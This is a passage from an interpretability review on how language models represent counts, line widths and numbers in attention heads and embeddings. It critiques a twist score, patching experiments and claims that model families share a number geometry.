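$$\|R\bar h_u-R\bar h_v\|=\|R(\bar h_u-\bar h_v)\|=\|\bar h_u-\bar h_v\|$$

The two lists of distances are then identical, so their correlation is 1 and the score is 0. The table shows how different maps affect the score for an example quantity with three values, whose average vectors are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2).

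| Map | Three distances afterwards | Twist score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 2.24 | 0 |
| Rotation by any angle | 1, 2, 2.24 | 0 |
| Scaling by 3 | 3, 6, 6.71 | 0 |
| Sign reversal | 1, 2, 2.24 | 0 |
| Projection onto the horizontal axis | 1, 0, 1 | 1.34 |

Only the projection raises the score, because it changes the distances by different proportions. Stretching the points unevenly would also raise it, so Qwen's score of 0.80 is evidence of a distortion, not a rotation.

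Haiku's twist also relates two quantities, the character count in the queries and the line width in the keys. The twist score uses only one quantity and no keys, so it can't measure an offset between the two. A head could match every count to a width exactly five characters larger and still have a twist score of zero.

Looking only at queries is also a problem because a change in the keys can compensate for a change in the queries and leave the attention the same. Two heads can attend identically and have different twist scores. In the example with three values, stretching the unchanged points a hundredfold along the horizontal axis would raise the score from 0 to about 1.3. Rotary embeddings limit these compensating changes but don't rule them all out.

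### What the patching tested

Bassi and Tomar also ran an intervention. They replaced the part of a token's vector that lies along the top three directions of the averages with the same part from a token with a different value, and measured how much their probe's accuracy fell. For indentation in Qwen, it fell from 90% to 38%. Doing the same with three random directions had almost no effect.

The two researchers caution that this shows where the information is concentrated, not whether the model uses it. We should expect a large drop even if the model doesn't use it, because the directions come from differences between the averages for each value, and a probe relies on much the same differences. The random directions are an easy control to beat because, as discussed earlier, they hold very little of the variance. To test behaviour, someone would have to make the same change and check whether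 the model indents its next line differently.

Some of the magnitude results are hard to interpret. The probe for Gemma-2-9B has an $R^2$ of −2.92 before any patching, which is far worse than always guessing the average. Patching the top three directions lowers $R^2$ by another 20, but the probe already wasn't working.

The features don't connect these results to the heads either. The clearest features are in the Gemma models, where some peak at particular depths or levels, as Haiku's do at particular character counts. But the highest twist scores are in Qwen3-4B, which had no ready-made feature dictionary.

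### Nobody has repeated the offset test

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of the offset alignment in any model other than Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech studied the same task but did not test attention heads. Bassi and Tomar studied heads, but they did not test an offset between two quantities.

Researchers could run a simple test on an open model that breaks lines well, such as Gemma-2-9B. They would wrap text at many widths and repeat the Haiku study's comparison of count and width probes for every head. If the model uses rotary embeddings, they would also have to include the rotation for a realistic distance between the two tokens.

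The closest result so far concerns a different task. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Three heads in layer 18 carry information from the word naming the unit of length to later positions in the sentence. Their combined output grows steadily as the sentence approaches the target length and is largest just before it. This pattern holds for several target lengths, so the heads aren't just responding to one fixed count.

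Like boundary heads, these "countdown heads" compare progress with a limit, and several of them work together. But the size of a head's output doesn't show how the head produces it. The output could grow because a rotation in the QK circuit aligns the current count with the target, or because earlier layers have already computed the remaining length and the heads only respond to the result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the query and key matrices as Gurnee and colleagues did.

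### The case for shared number geometry

The strongest evidence that model families share a geometry comes from the tokens for numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. It measured how similar the vectors are for every pair of numbers within each model, then how closely these similarities match between models, which doesn't require aligning the models' coordinates. In every pair of models, the similarities matched more closely for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens, though some of the Phi models matched the rest less closely.

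They also split each model's vectors into waves and ranked the frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it is the largest number that gives perfect agreement, so the result is a little neater than it would be at another cutoff. The overlap is still far more than chance would give, since two random sets of 63 from about 500 possible frequencies would have only about eight in common.

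Štefánik and colleagues call number representations "broadly interchangeable", but they tested this between layers of the same model. A probe trained on one layer of Llama could usually read numbers from its other layers, except the first and last. They did not put one family's number vectors into another family's model. That test would require finding a map between the two models' coordinates, then checking whether the second model still did arithmetic correctly.

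At least one model is an exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the number vectors of OLMo 2 32B deviate from the wave pattern. The later study left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so it couldn't follow up on this result.

### How much shared frequencies show

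Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that matching frequencies can arise without a useful representation. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, older recurrent networks and simple word embeddings. The same peaks appear without any model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

They then tested whether a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored close to 0 after training on the same text, even though its peak at period 10 was larger. A peak at this period shows only that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. In the LSTM, the vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the ten groups overlap.

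The useful structure depends on both the text and the training algorithm. When the researchers moved number sequences into unrelated passages, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs, the score fell to chance. The peaks remained in both cases. The same transformer scored 85 with one training algorithm and 72 with another.

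These results weaken the evidence from shared frequencies, but they don't refute the claim that families share a number geometry. Fu and colleagues found that pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters also pass the harder test almost perfectly for periods of 2, 5 and 10. Štefánik and colleagues could read numbers from most layers of six models with more than 90% accuracy. The similarity across models probably arises because they learn from similar text with similar tokenizers, which is close to Karkada and colleagues' explanation for months and years.

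Models that agree at the input can still differ deeper in the network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that layer 18 of a Llama model represents sums with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and that similar patterns appear when the model works with hours, months and weekdays. In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026) reproduced the six periods in Llama-3.1-8B but saw strong signals for only two of them, 2 and 100, in Qwen-2.5-7B. Yudin, an independent researcher, calls the Qwen result preliminary and studied that model in less detail.

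### The same curve with different heads

Even if two models share a representation, their heads may use it differently. For example, two models could place character counts on identical curves but detect the end of a line in different ways. The first could use boundary heads, as Haiku does, which compare the count with the line width through a rotation. The second could have no such rotation. Instead, a head always attends to the previous newline and copies the line width to the current position, and an MLP layer then subtracts the count from it. Both models would break lines correctly, and T-Tech would find the same curve and the same probe scores in both.

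Researchers could use the earlier test of attention peaks at several line widths to distinguish these designs before training any probes for line width. A boundary head's attention to the newline should peak near the end of the line, while the copying head's attention should stay level.

Existing measurements also distinguish patterns in the representation from what the attention heads do. Štefánik and colleagues probed the parts of each layer in a small Llama model and found that the attention layers' output largely breaks the wave pattern for numbers. The MLP layers then restore much of it, but the pattern survives from layer to layer mainly because the residual stream carries earlier information forward. A stable curve in the residual stream may therefore be weak evidence about the attention heads along the way.

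The location of a curve matters as well as its shape, because a head reads only certain directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, using sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other tasks. Within a model, the numbers had nearly the same arrangement in each task. After the best rotation and scaling, the remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. But in Qwen2.5-Math, most pairs of tasks used largely separate subspaces. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another, so a head that reads the numbers in one task could miss them in another. Hu and colleagues present the low mismatch as a sign of common structure across model families, but they measured it between tasks within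 each model.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, report a similar split between families. On prompts from a single subject area, the vectors that heads extract in the last layer lie mostly along one or two directions in Pythia, Phi-2, Llama and Mistral models, and position along the main direction is related to how uncertain the model is about the next token. The attention patterns vary more between families. In models with standard attention, heads focus on fewer positions in later layers, but this effect is weaker in Llama, where groups of heads share keys and values, and weak or irregular in Mistral. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the main direction in Pythia-410M, the geometry broke down, but the model's handling of uncertainty didn't worsen by a corresponding amount.
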